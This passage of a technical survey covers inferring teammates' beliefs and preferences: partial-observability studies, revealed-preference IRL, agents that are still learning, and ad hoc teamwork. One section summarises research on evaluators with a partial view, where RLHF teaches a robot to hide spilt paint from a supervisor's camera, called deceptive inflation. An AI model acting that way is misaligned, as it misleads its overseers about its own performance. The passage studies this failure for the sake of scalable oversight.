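All these methods assume that the learner can work out what the agent believes from what the agent has been able to see. Kolb and Feigh (2024), in *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, tested this assumption with people. Participants played a game in which they cooked and served soup with a robot partner, and could see only a half-circle of the kitchen in front of them. Every 30 seconds the game paused and they answered two multiple-choice questions, such as where the nearest tomato was or how many more soups the team could make. Of 42 people recruited online, 30 met the minimum standard for participation.

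The robot kept its own record of the kitchen and filtered out anything the player could not have seen. Either a set of handwritten rules or the language model GPT-4 then predicted the player's answers from what remained.

With a full view of the kitchen, the rules agreed with players 55% to 75% of the time on average, counting near misses as half. GPT-4 did slightly better than the rules with a full view ($p=0.09$) and about as well with a restricted one. Kolb and Feigh had expected accuracy to fall sharply when the robot saw less, but they found no significant drop across 14 fields of view. The robot was helped by always having the positions of the player and the appliances, and by having the starting position of every object.

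The players' answers matched the robot's estimate of what each player had seen almost exactly as often as they matched the truth. So in this game, tracking a player's line of sight gave the robot almost no advantage over assuming that the player knew everything. Kolb and Feigh explain that players soon saw most of the changes that mattered but did not always remember them.

The belief update at the start of this section assumes that the teammate never forgets. If the teammate saw the last pair of thick gloves leave the cupboard on Monday and goes to look for them there on Thursday, a learner using that update will be certain that the teammate knows the cupboard is empty. It will then wrongly infer, again, that the teammate likes walking. A learner for real teammates probably needs to model their memory as well as their vision. The study did not test any inference about preferences, because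 everyone in the kitchen had the same goal of making soup.

### Testing preferences without a model of the senses

Economists can draw conclusions from choices while assuming much less about how people make them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies their approach to IRL, for example to infer the objective of an adversary's radar. The method first tests whether any utility function could explain the choices. It describes the utility functions that fit only if the choices pass this test.

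Suppose a teammate has ten hours to sand and paint panels, and always prefers to finish more of either. On Monday, sanding a panel takes one hour and painting one takes two. The teammate sands two and paints four. On Tuesday the times are swapped, and the teammate sands four and paints two. Each day's output would have taken only eight hours on the other day. Monday's choice therefore implies that the teammate prefers Monday's output, and Tuesday's choice implies the opposite, so no utility function can explain both.

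Afriat's theorem, which dates from 1967, states that contradictions of this kind are the only obstacle. Let $\alpha_k$ be the prices on occasion $k$ (here, hours per panel) and $\beta_k$ the amounts chosen. Some utility function explains all the choices exactly when there are numbers $\phi_k$ and $\lambda_k>0$ such that, for every pair of occasions $k$ and $s$,

$$\phi_s-\phi_k-\lambda_k\,\alpha_k^\top(\beta_s-\beta_k)\le 0$$

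Linear programming can check this quickly. Each solution gives a utility function that fits, $U(\beta)=\min_k\{\phi_k+\lambda_k\alpha_k^\top(\beta-\beta_k)\}$. Many such functions usually exist, and Krishnamurthy argues that a single best estimate would be useless, since any increasing transformation of a utility function explains the same choices. The learner should keep the whole set and predict from it.

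Krishnamurthy also considers Bayesian agents that observe the state imperfectly and choose how closely to look. We can derive a simple test for an agent of this kind. Whenever it chooses $a$, whatever it has just seen, $a$ must look at least as good to it as any alternative $a'$. This must then hold on average over all the occasions when it chose $a$. If its beliefs are accurate on average,

$$\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,\big[U(s,a)-U(s,a')\big]\ge 0$$

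where $P(s\mid a)$ is how often the state turned out to be $s$ when the agent chose $a$. The learner needs to find out the true state, perhaps afterwards, but it needs no model of the agent's senses.

In the gloves example, let the trip lower the teammate's utility by 1 and let the thick gloves be worth $w$. Suppose the cupboard held a thick pair on 60% of the days when the teammate went to look and on 20% of the days when they didn't. Going was worthwhile on average, so $0.6w\ge 1$. On the other days, staying was at least as good on average, so $0.2w\le 1$. The thick gloves are therefore worth between about 1.7 and 5. The learner can find these bounds without knowing whether the teammate looked through the frosted panel, asked a colleague or noticed a delivery van.

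If the cupboard is always empty and the teammate keeps going to it, the condition becomes $-1\ge 0$, which no value of $w$ can satisfy. An ordinary learner would have returned some strange preference. With this method, the contradiction shows that the teammate's beliefs, the assumed penalty for the trip or the assumption of perfect choice must be wrong, but not which one. The method is also of little use for an agent that makes occasional errors, unless the inequalities allow some slack.

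### Evaluators who see only part of the behaviour

People who judge an AI system's behaviour often see only some of it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, evaluators compare pairs of behaviours, the learner infers a reward function from their choices, and the system trains to maximise that reward. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what happens when the evaluators have a partial view. The evaluator sees observations $o$, has a belief $P_H(\tau\mid o)$ about which trajectory $\tau$ produced them, and compares expected values:

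$$P(o_1\succ o_2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\beta[\bar G(o_1)-\bar G(o_2)]\big)},\qquad \bar G(o)=\sum_\tau P_H(\tau\mid o)\,G(\tau)$$

where $G(\tau)$ is the total reward of a trajectory. A learner that assumes the evaluator saw everything will credit each trajectory with $\bar G$ instead of $G$.

Suppose a robot has to deal with spilt paint, and a supervisor judges it through a camera that doesn't show the space behind the pallets. Mopping up the paint is worth 5, and leaving it behind the pallets is worth −5. When the supervisor sees a clean floor, they believe there is a 90% chance that the robot mopped up the paint and a 10% chance that it pushed the paint behind the pallets.

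| What the robot does | True value | Value the supervisor credits |
|---|---|---|
| Mops up while off camera | 5 | 4 |
| Hides the paint and uses the time saved for a visible job worth 1 | −4 | 5 |
| Mops in front of the camera, which costs 0.5 in extra time | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Training on this feedback teaches the robot to hide the paint. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the robot makes the supervisor overestimate how well it did. If the robot couldn't hide the paint, it would learn to waste time mopping where the supervisor can watch, which they call overjustification. They prove that if this kind of training produces a policy that isn't truly optimal, the policy must show at least one of these faults relative to an optimal one.

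A learner that knows what the supervisor believes can do better. From clips of mopping on camera, it learns that mopping is worth 5. The supervisor values an unexplained clean floor at 4, so $0.9\times5+0.1\,x=4$, and hidden paint, which the supervisor has never seen, must be worth $x=-5$. Without any clips of mopping, the learner would have one equation with two unknowns. Lang and colleagues show that, in general, feedback sometimes determines the reward of every trajectory up to a constant and sometimes leaves an ambiguity that no amount of feedback can remove.

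The calculation is sensitive to the assumed belief. If the learner assumed the supervisor was 95% sure of the mopping, it would infer a value of −15 for hidden paint. At 80% it would infer zero, meaning that the supervisor doesn't mind hidden paint.

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) look for conditions under which the learner doesn't need an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs. They find that a model flexible enough to cover the true one may suffice. They tentatively propose building such a model from the internal representations of a large pretrained AI model, adapted to mimic the evaluator. The adapted model would have to represent what the supervisor thinks happened behind the pallets, even where the AI model could detect that the supervisor was mistaken.

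## When the observed agent is still learning

A new teammate chooses between two trolleys for each trip. The blue one suits them better, by 2 on the usual scale, but they don't know that yet. For the first 20 trips they take each trolley half the time. After that they know which one they prefer, and as a softmax agent with $\beta=1$ they take the blue one on 88% of trips.

A learner that sees only the first 20 trips will infer that the teammate is indifferent. After 100 trips, the blue trolley's share is about 80% and the learner infers a difference of 1.4, which rises to 1.9 after 1,000 trips. At the miswired hoist, the false belief never changed, so more observation made the robot surer of its mistake. A newcomer's beliefs improve, so waiting helps, but how much depends on how the newcomer learns.

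### Two models of a beginner

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove what a learner can infer under two models of a beginner. (They call the observed agent the "learner" and our learner the "predictor".) In the simplest version, there are no states, and the agent faces the same choice $T$ times. It sees its reward each time and gradually finds out the true reward $R^*(a) \in [0, 1]$ of each action. The learner sees only the actions and makes a new estimate $R_t$ before each one.

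The first model limits the agent's regret, the total reward it loses by not taking the best action every time:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[R^*_{\max}-R^*(a_t)\big]\;\le\;f(T)$$

Here $R^*_{\max}$ is the reward of the best action, and $f(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$, so the average loss per choice approaches zero as $T$ grows. If $f(T)=\sqrt T$, the agent may lose an average of 0.1 per choice over 100 choices but only 0.01 over 10,000. In an environment with states, the agent's reward is compared with that of the best policy run from the start.

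In the second model the agent follows a softmax policy over its current estimates $\hat R_t$, and these estimates converge to the truth:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_a\big|\hat R_t(a)-R^*(a)\big|\;\le\;f(T)$$

With states, the agent estimates action values instead of rewards, and a separate limit applies to each state.

Neither model is a special case of the other. The teammate with the trolleys fits the second but not the first, because they keep taking the worse trolley on 12% of trips and their average loss stays at 0.24 per trip. An agent with vanishing regret can fit the first but not the second, because it may settle on one action and never try the others again.

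### Copying the last action

Under the first model, the learner can do well by copying. Before each choice, it guesses that the agent's last action has a reward of 1 and all the others 0. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure the best-response error, the total reward someone would lose by always taking the action the current guess favours. That person copies the agent one step late, so they repeat its mistakes and may make one more at the first step, when there is nothing to copy. The error is therefore at most $1+f(T)$.

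When the environment has states, the learner copies the last action the agent took in the same state, and the stated bound is $|S|+f(T)$, which allows one blind guess per state. This bound can fail when a mistake can't be undone. Suppose the left door leads to a room where every step earns 1, and the right door leads to a room with no exit where every step earns 0. The agent goes left at once and has no regret. A learner who guesses wrongly at the first step loses 1 at every later step, far more than the bound allows. The argument works if we score the guesses only in the states the agent visits, and if a given mistake always loses the same amount of reward, at most 1.

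Copying finds a good action but doesn't show how much better it is than the others. Under the first model, no method can guarantee learning this difference. For example, a teammate who picks the first of three sanders every day may value all three at 1/3, or may value the first at 1 and the others at 0. Their regret is zero in both cases. The first sander's value differs by 2/3 between the cases, so any estimate of it is off by at least 1/3 in one of them. After 300 days, the learner's total error is at least 100 in one of the cases, and watching for longer doesn't reduce the daily error.

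| What the learner wants to get right | Vanishing regret | Converging softmax |
|---|---|---|
| A good action | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| The agent's eventual softmax policy | Impossible to guarantee | Conjectured |
| The sizes of the rewards or action values | Impossible to guarantee | Guaranteed |

### Averaging past choices

The last row differs because a softmax agent with a fixed $\beta$ never stops trying the worse actions, and how often it tries them depends on how much worse they are. An agent with vanishing regret need not keep providing this evidence, so only the softmax agent lets the learner work out how much worse each action is.

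To do so, it takes the share $p_t(a)$ of past choices that went to each action and inverts the softmax:

$$R_t(a)=\frac1\beta\Big(\log p_t(a)-\frac1{|A|}\sum_{a'}\log p_t(a')\Big)+\frac{\sigma}{|A|}$$

where $\sigma$ is the sum of all the true rewards, which the learner has to know or fix by convention. This is the calculation that gave 1.4 and then 1.9 for the trolleys. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, after $n=t-1$ choices and with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, the largest error in $R_t$ is at most

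$$\frac{2}{\beta\kappa_t}\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{2|A|(T-1)}{\epsilon}}+\frac{f(n)}{n\,\kappa_t}$$

The first term covers chance variation in the agent's choices, and the second covers the agent's early ignorance. Both shrink with time. The number $\kappa_t$ is the smallest probability of any action, either in the record so far or in the agent's eventual policy, so a single action the agent very rarely takes can make the bound useless. The bound is loose even for the trolleys. After 1,000 trips the first term alone is about 2.5 (with $\epsilon=0.05$), while the typical error in the inferred difference would be nearer 0.1.

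The learner also needs the value of $\beta$, and the guarantee covers only errors made after the agent has tried every action at least once. In a workshop with hundreds of tools, that could take years.

With states, the same method recovers the agent's action values, provided that the learner fixes their sum in every state. Fixing the sum removes only a harmless constant when there are no states, but with states it fixes one number per state, which is the freedom $h(s)$ that let different rewards explain the same behaviour. The learner therefore learns how the actions in each state compare, but not which reward function would predict the teammate's behaviour on a newly waxed floor.

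Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave the other two softmax cases, with and without states, as conjectures. In the case without states, they expect some method to keep the total error in the predicted policy to order $\beta\sqrt{|A|T}$, which would also limit the best-response error. Averaging already gives a weaker guarantee. If every estimated reward is within $e$ of the truth, the action that looks best is at most $2e$ worse than the true best. The conjectured bound would improve on this because it doesn't get worse when some actions are rare.

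### When the learner knows how the agent explores

The three-sander example works because vanishing regret is a weak assumption. But a learner that also knows how the agent explores can often recover reward sizes. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues prove this in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021) for the multi-armed bandit, a repeated choice among options ("arms") with unknown average rewards.

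One of their agents tries all the options in turn and drops an option for good once its average reward falls far enough behind the leader's. After $n$ tries of each option, "far enough" means a gap of

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n}}$$

The learner sees no rewards, but it sees when the agent drops each option, and it can use this formula to estimate the gap between that option and the best one. With $T=10{,}000$, an option the agent drops after 295 tries is about 0.5 worse than the best, and one it drops after 1,179 tries is about 0.25 worse. If the learner doesn't know the constant in the formula, it can still tell that the first gap is twice the second.

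Guo and colleagues also prove that, for any agent and any method of inference, the worst-case error in an option's value is at least $1/(16\sqrt n)$ if the agent tries that option $n$ times on average. An agent that wastes fewer tries is therefore harder to learn from. Exploration alone is also not enough to reveal the options' values. An agent might choose at random for a fixed period and then commit to whichever option did best. Its average regret vanishes, but the length of its exploration does not depend on the rewards, so the observer learns which option won but not by how much.

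Guo and colleagues had in mind automated experiments, such as a search for the best way to charge a battery, where somebody has chosen and recorded the algorithm. An observer has no such record of how a new teammate learns.

Sometimes a learner needs to know what the agent believes now, not what it will eventually prefer. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, recover these current estimates from how the agent divides its choices. Their reference agent picks option $a$ with probability

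$$q_a=v\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\kappa}{\sigma_a}\right)$$

where $\mu_a$ is its estimate of the option's reward, $\sigma_a$ is its uncertainty, $v$ is a known increasing function, and $\kappa$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The uncertainty depends only on how often the agent has tried each option, not on the results, so a learner that knows the agent's initial uncertainty and the noise in the rewards can compute it. Inverting $v$ then gives the estimated gap between any two options.

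This works only while the agent is undecided. Suppose there are two options, $\sigma=0.1$, and $v$ is the normal distribution function. If the learner estimates the favourite's probability as 0.609 when it is really 0.6, its estimate of the gap is off by about 0.005. If it estimates 0.999 when the probability is really 0.99, the estimate of the gap is off by 0.15. Petriconi and colleagues therefore ignore the rounds in which the agent has nearly decided. The learner also needs a good estimate of $q$ at each moment, which is hard to get when the agent makes each choice only once. In one experiment, their simulated agent updated only after every 500 to 2,000 choices.

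In an MDP, the observer can use changes in the agent's whole policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* takes a series of the agent's policies, with behaviour under each, and looks for a reward function that explains each successive update.

The learner in that 2020 paper is given the agent's policies, whereas the one in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) is given only states and actions. The 2024 method assumes the agent improves by small steps of a known size. The size matters because each update is proportional to the step size times the reward, so a learner that assumed half the true step size would infer rewards twice as large as the true ones.

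### Regret when the alternatives have prices

Low regret can reveal how much someone values a thing if the analyst knows what each alternative would have brought and cost. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) applies this to advertisers who bid repeatedly for space beside search results. Suppose an advertiser's bids brought 100 clicks for 200 coins. A higher fixed bid would have brought 150 clicks for 500 coins, and a lower one 50 clicks for 50 coins. If the advertiser has no regret about either alternative, a click must be worth between 3 and 6 coins to them. If one of the alternatives could have left them up to 50 coins better off, the range widens to between 2 and 7. The smaller the regret, the fewer values fit the behaviour, as Hartline (2026) notes in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*. The analyst usually doesn't know the regret, and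 one common choice is to pick the value per click that makes the regret smallest.

Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested that choice on 120 people with randomly assigned values. Each group of five took part in 1,500 auctions over 25 minutes. On data from the second half of each session, the method's overall error was 23% under one payment rule and 26% under another, at least as low as the error of methods that assume the bidders have reached an equilibrium.

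Bidders varied widely around the average. Those with the highest value lost less than 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, while those with the lowest value lost more than half because they kept overbidding for places they could win only at a loss. Under the first payment rule, the error was about 13% for the highest-value bidders and about 40% for the lowest. The method inferred from the low-value bidders' persistence that they valued clicks more than they did. Since the values were random, the overbidding can't have come from differences in ability or education.

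### Helping someone who is still finding out what they like

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) introduces a setting in which the robot acts as well as observes. In each round the person asks for an option, and the robot sees the request but may choose a different option. The person then sees the robot's choice and the resulting reward, but the robot never sees the reward.

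If the person already knows what they like and only occasionally requests the wrong thing, the robot can choose whatever they have requested most often. The mistakes are independent, so they average out, and the expected total loss stays finite however long the two work together.

One mistake by a beginner can cause the next, so the mistakes don't average out. Suppose a teammate knows that the old trolley runs well on half of all trips. A new trolley runs well on 80% of trips, but it jams the first time they try it. If the teammate always asks for the trolley with the better average so far, they will ask for the old one from then on, because the new one's average is zero. A robot that assumes the teammate's tastes are settled counts each request as further evidence that they prefer the old trolley, and keeps bringing it. The pair lose an average of 0.3 good runs per trip indefinitely. Chan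 and colleagues prove that getting stuck in this way has a positive probability in a bandit with one known and one unknown option.

If a robot knows that its teammate is still learning, it can occasionally bring the new trolley without being asked. Chan and colleagues show that the average loss shrinks to zero if the robot keeps trying every option in this way, less and less often but without ever stopping, and otherwise brings the option requested most often. This result still requires the person to ask most often for the option with the best average so far.

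Recommender systems face a similar problem, since a user who turns down an unfamiliar item learns nothing about it. In *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2022) designed a system that offers two items at a time and observes only which one the user picks. Over $T$ rounds, its regret grows at most on the order of $T^{1/2+\gamma}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where a larger $\gamma$ means that the user learns more slowly or explores more erratically. At $\gamma=1/2$ the bound is proportional to $T$, so the system may never improve.

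Chan and colleagues tested how much it helps a robot to model the way a person learns. They simulated people who had 50 rounds with four options, each of which could succeed or fail. They trained one robot for each way of learning and another that assumed the person's tastes were settled. The table shows how much the robot changed the total number of successes.

| How the simulated person learns | Robot models this correctly | Robot assumes settled tastes |
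|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best average so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might be very good, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Assuming that the person's tastes were settled did more harm than good in four of the five cases. It also made the inference worse for three of the five kinds of learner. After five choices, the robot that made this assumption gave the true success rates a lower probability density than it had before it saw anything. The loss in the last row of the middle column comes from imperfect training, since a robot that only obeyed would have lost nothing. A wrong model of learning can also do harm. The person in the first row benefited only from the robot trained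 for them.

In the second row, a poor learner helped by a trained robot does surprisingly well, with a regret of 3.5 over 50 rounds against 3.2 for the best strategy without help. This person switches after every failure, so they abandon even the best option whenever it fails and never settle. But they ask for the same trolley again only after a successful trip, so the robot can infer from each request how the last trip went. It therefore has a complete record of successes and failures, and can use it to run the best strategy.

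More skilful learners may reveal less through their choices. Someone who weighs up their whole history may ask for the same trolley after a bad trip as after a good one, so the robot can't tell how the trip went. Across a dozen variants, Chan and colleagues found that the pair's regret was lower when the person's first five requests carried more information about the best option ($r=-0.82$).

The advantage of switching after every failure depends on the robot being able to ignore the person's request. When Chan and colleagues had the two take turns, the person's own choices always went ahead, so each switch away from a good option wasted a trip and the strategy became less attractive. The advantage also depends on the robot having a correct model of the switching rule. This person's regret was roughly twice as high with a robot that assumed fixed preferences as with one that had the correct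 model. All these people were simulated, and a robot in a real workshop would first have to find out how its teammate learns.

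## Joining a team whose task and goals are unknown

In most of the examples so far, the robot knew the team's job and was unsure only of its teammate's preferences or beliefs. A robot that joins the storeroom for a single shift may not know the job either. If people are moving boxes and nobody has time to explain, the robot has to work out what they are doing before it can help.

Joining an unfamiliar team is the problem of ad hoc teamwork, which Stone and colleagues introduced in 2010. Most early work on it assumed that the newcomer knew the task. In *Ad hoc teamwork by learning teammates' task*, Melo and Sardinha (2015) dropped that assumption and divided the problem into three parts: identifying the task, identifying how the teammates carry it out, and planning what to do.

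One example is a company where two programs buy parts and assemble computers. One specialises in monitors and the other in desktop machines. If one fails, a general-purpose program takes over. The replacement has to work out which program it is replacing and how the remaining program picks suppliers, then order from the same supplier to save on shipping.

These parts are hard to separate. An order for a motherboard suggests that the monitor job is vacant, but only if the remaining program buys parts for its own speciality. In Melo and Sardinha's model, the teammate also adapts to the newcomer's recent actions, so some of the behaviour the newcomer observes is a response to its own behaviour.

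### Recognising a task from a library

One approach gives the newcomer a library of possible tasks and has it keep a probability for each. *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* (Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, 2022) presents a version called ATPO for a newcomer that sees only part of the environment, can't see its teammates' actions and receives no rewards.

Each task $k$ in the library is a complete POMDP from the newcomer's point of view. Its transition model already includes the teammates' behaviour:

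$$P_k(y\mid x,a)=\sum_{a'}\pi_k(a'\mid x)\,T_k(y\mid x,a,a')$$

Here $a$ is the newcomer's action, $a'$ is what the teammates do, and $\pi_k$ is how they behave when they are doing task $k$. The sum averages over everything the teammates might do, so the newcomer only has to see some of the results. After taking action $a_t$ and observing $z_{t+1}$, it updates the probability of each task:

$$p_{t+1}(k)\;\propto\;p_t(k)\sum_{x,y}b_{k,t}(x)\,P_k(y\mid x,a_t)\,O_k(z_{t+1}\mid y,a_t)$$

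The belief state $b_{k,t}$ is what the newcomer would believe about the environment if the task were $k$, and $O_k$ gives the probability of each observation. The sum is therefore the probability, under task $k$, of what the newcomer has just seen.

Suppose the storeroom robot has two tasks in its library, restocking and cleaning, and considers them equally likely. It can't see the teammate, but it can see a pile of boxes by the door. Each minute, the pile shrinks with probability 0.6 if the teammate is restocking and 0.1 if they are cleaning. When the robot sees the pile shrink, the probability it assigns to restocking rises from 50% to 86%. If the pile doesn't change in the next minute, that probability falls to 73%, and if the pile shrinks again in the minute after, it rises to 94%.

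To act, the newcomer mixes the best policies for each task, which it has computed in advance:

$$\pi_t(a)=\sum_k p_t(k)\,\hat\pi_k(a\mid b_{k,t})$$

The robot needs no rewards while it works because every task in the library comes with a reward function. When it assigns 94% probability to restocking and 6% to cleaning, it follows the corresponding plans with those probabilities, so its expected loss at that step is at most 6% of the most that a single wrong action could lose. Ribeiro and colleagues also state a bound on the total loss over many steps, but an algebra error in the last line of their proof makes the printed bound tighter than the argument supports.

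A clear weakness of the mixture is that each policy in it assumes the task is already known, so the robot never acts just to find out which task it faces. One of Melo and Sardinha's two methods treats the task as a hidden part of the state. A newcomer that plans this way can value an action for what it would reveal, but the planning is harder.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested ATPO in three simulated settings, with 32 trials for each task. In the first, two hunters had to catch two sleeping animals on a five-by-five grid, and the four tasks differed in where the animals slept. The newcomer could see only the neighbouring cells and didn't know its own position. Its moves failed 30% of the time, and it missed things in view just as often. ATPO took slightly longer than an agent that knew the task, but was faster than an older method that treated the most likely state as certain. ATPO's performance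 declined only a little as the library grew to ten tasks.

In the second setting the prey moved, and the three "tasks" were three styles of hunting the teammate might use. ATPO did almost as well as an agent that knew the style. The third setting was a cooking game with six types of teammate. ATPO identified the type within ten steps on average and made about as many soups as an agent that knew the type from the start. A rival method that could see the teammate's actions did no better, although ATPO could see the whole kitchen in this game.

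Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, in *Making Friends in the Dark*, later extended the tests to 70 POMDPs from 11 domains. All of them were small, because someone has to specify each model and the newcomer has to solve it. In the hunting game, solving the larger POMDPs took several orders of magnitude longer than solving their fully observable versions, and the newcomer has to solve a POMDP for every task in its library.

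### Learning to recognise tasks from experience

*RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2026) replaces the handwritten models with training. The newcomer first works with each known team on each known task and learns a policy for each combination by ordinary reinforcement learning. It stores its own actions and partial observations, labelled with the team and the task. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary, then learns to predict the label from these records. When the newcomer joins a team, the network's output replaces $p_t(k)$ in the mixture.

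The newcomer never needs to see the full state or its teammates' actions, even in training, but it needs rewards while it practises. Training can also introduce a bias. The newcomer's own actions in the stored data differ from task to task, so the network can learn to treat them as evidence of which task it faces, and acting on a wrong guess could then strengthen it. ATPO avoids this because the probability of the newcomer's own action is the same under every task and cancels out.

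Ribeiro and colleagues used two games, foraging for apples and surrounding prey, on grids with up to 970,200 states, whereas ATPO had handled at most 4,831. The newcomer could see a five-by-five window around itself. Teams differed in how they chose and approached a target, and tasks differed in which side each member had to approach the target from. The table shows the average number of steps to finish on the ten-by-ten grids for the version of RecBayes that learns a model of each game.

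| Game and what is unknown | Original team member | Newcomer told the team and task | RecBayes | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, task | 9 | 22 | 34 | 412 |
| Foraging, team | 11 | 15 | 26 | 230 |
| Foraging, both | 10 | 19 | 35 | 339 |
| Prey, task | 12 | 16 | 59 | 458 |
| Prey, team | 42 | 20 | 19 | 271 |
| Prey, both | 25 | 18 | 34 | 353 |

Ribeiro and colleagues put these results on a scale where random actions score 0 and the original team member scores 1, and they call anything above 0.9 near optimal. This version of RecBayes scored above 0.9 in 11 of 12 cases. An agent much slower than the original member can still score well on this scale because random actions take so long. In foraging with an unknown task, RecBayes scored 0.94 even though it took more than three times as long as the original member.

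By the end of an episode, the network had identified every combination correctly. It identified tasks sooner than teams, but not knowing the task slowed the newcomer down more than not knowing the team. Ribeiro and colleagues explain that a newcomer that is wrong about the task is more likely to act badly than one that is wrong about its teammates.

### When the true task is not in the library

Both methods assume that the library contains the true task. If it doesn't, the probabilities still add up to one, so the newcomer can become certain of the wrong task.

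Suppose the storeroom teammate is taking inventory and, in 40% of minutes, removes a box from the pile to count its contents. After an hour the pile has shrunk 24 times. It would have shrunk about 36 times if the teammate were restocking and about 6 times if they were cleaning, so neither explanation fits. But because the robot compares only those two, it ends up favouring restocking by roughly a million to one. It will then start putting boxes on shelves while its teammate is trying to count them.

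The robot could detect the problem by checking how well its most probable explanation predicts the data. If the teammate were restocking, a count as low as 24 would be very unlikely. The designer could also add an entry for "something else", under which every rate of shrinking is equally likely. The count would be about 20 times as likely under this entry as under restocking. The robot still wouldn't know what the task is, but this result could prompt it to ask or to stay out of the way.

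Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that people don't come from a finite set of known types, and that all the teammates in their experiments were simulated. A robot would need a very large library to cover what people in a storeroom might do.

### Inferring goals without a list of tasks

The learner can infer a reward function for its teammates and help them maximise it, rather than choose from a list of tasks. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues designed a method that does this quickly enough to be used during the task, in *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward*.

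To avoid planning separately for every candidate reward function, Zhang and colleagues prepare examples in advance. They sample many reward functions, train an agent on each, and record what these agents do. This gives $m$ examples $(o_j,a_j,R_j)$ of an observation, an action and the reward function behind it. The probability that an agent with reward $R$ would take action $a$ after observing $o$ is then approximately

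$$\hat p(o,a\mid R)\;\propto\;\sum_{j=1}^{m}K\big((o,a),(o_j,a_j)\big)\,\frac{K_R(R,R_j)}{\sum_{l}K_R(R,R_l)}$$

Strictly, this is the joint probability of the observation and the action. The functions $K$ and $K_R$ are large when their two arguments are similar, so the learner is estimating how often agents with similar rewards did something similar. It multiplies these probabilities over everything it has seen the unknown agent do, then by a prior, to get a posterior over rewards without any new planning.

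Zhang and colleagues also train the newcomer's policy in advance, using the sampled rewards and the agents trained on them. This single policy, $\pi(a\mid o,R)$, takes the reward function as an input. After joining the team, the newcomer inputs its current estimate of $R$ and changes its behaviour immediately.

They argue that this estimate should be the average of the posterior rather than its most likely value. Suppose the robot gives 60% probability to a spill penalty of 2 and 40% to a penalty of 30, and knows that paint spills on one in ten trips over the ridged floor. The short route looks better by 0.8 if the robot uses the most likely penalty, but worse by 0.32 if it uses the average, which is 13.2. The average is the right estimate here because a plan's value falls in proportion to the penalty, so even a small chance of a large penalty should count.

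Zhang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, a standard way to estimate action values by trial and error, converges to the correct values when it uses the inferred rewards. They assume a finite MDP, learning steps that shrink at a suitable rate, and an inferred reward that is correct on average. To justify the last assumption, they cite a result that requires a prior that gives some probability to rewards near the true one, and unlimited data from the training agents and the unknown agent.

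But the cited result shows only that the posterior settles on rewards that correctly predict the unknown agent's behaviour. Many reward functions can do that, so the proof must also assume a set of candidates in which only the true one fits. Otherwise the newcomer may converge on the best way to help with the wrong goal.

In the experiments, which used a version of the video game StarCraft, each unknown agent's goal was limited to some mixture of keeping its own side healthy and damaging the enemy, and the newcomer had to infer the mixture. On one map, Zhang and colleagues paired their newcomer with 11 unknown agents in turn. It earned an average reward of 2.31, against 2.07 for the best agent with a fixed style and 1.80 for the best agent trained to cope with many rewards at once. It was the best partner for 9 of the 11 agents, and the other two did slightly better with a partner of their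 own kind.

In a simpler game, the unknown agents changed their goals every 20 rounds, and the newcomer adapted within 5 to 10 rounds. It had no list of tasks but still needed a list of the things an agent might care about.

### Teammates who are guessing about one another

Like the robot, people who have just met have to act on guesses about what the others want. A learner that assumes they already know will misread their behaviour.

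Suppose it takes two people to lift a crate. A teammate can wait at the hoist for a colleague, which lowers utility by 1 through lost time, while lifting the crate adds $w$. If the teammate believes the colleague will come with probability $q$, the log-odds of waiting are $qw-1$ (with $\beta=1$). On first shifts with new colleagues, the teammate waits half the time, so $qw=1$. If half of all colleagues are helpful and come 90% of the time, while the rest come 10% of the time, then $q=0.5$ and $w=2$. A learner that knows today's colleague is helpful, and assumes the teammate knows it too, will use $q=0.9$ and infer that $w$ is about 1.1 instead of 2.

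The learner can do better by also watching the colleague. After the colleague has come to help once, the teammate should be 90% sure that the colleague is helpful and expect them to come next time with probability 0.82. The learner can therefore calculate $q$ from events that the teammate saw, much as Bayesian theory of mind calculates a person's belief from what they can see.

Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, built a method on this idea, called MIRL-ToM. It starts with a few profiles, each a reward function that a team member might plausibly have. For every member, the learner works out how a teammate's belief about their profile $m$ would have changed after each action $a$:

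$$b'(m)\;\propto\;P(a\mid m,\text{history})\;b(m)$$

The learner then runs maximum-entropy IRL for one member at a time. To predict what that member would do, it simulates the others according to the member's beliefs about them at that moment. The profiles represent the members' guesses about one another, and the final reward functions don't have to match any of the profiles.

Wu and colleagues tested this on two simulated rescuers, a medic and an explorer, who had to meet to evacuate each victim. The learner received 16 recordings of 25 steps each. The researchers then compared the feature totals produced by the inferred reward with those in the recordings.

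| Reward used to produce the behaviour | Medic | Explorer |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, run again | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Inferred, with the true profile among the candidates | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| Inferred, without the true profile | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| Opposite of the true reward | 30.6 | 14.8 |

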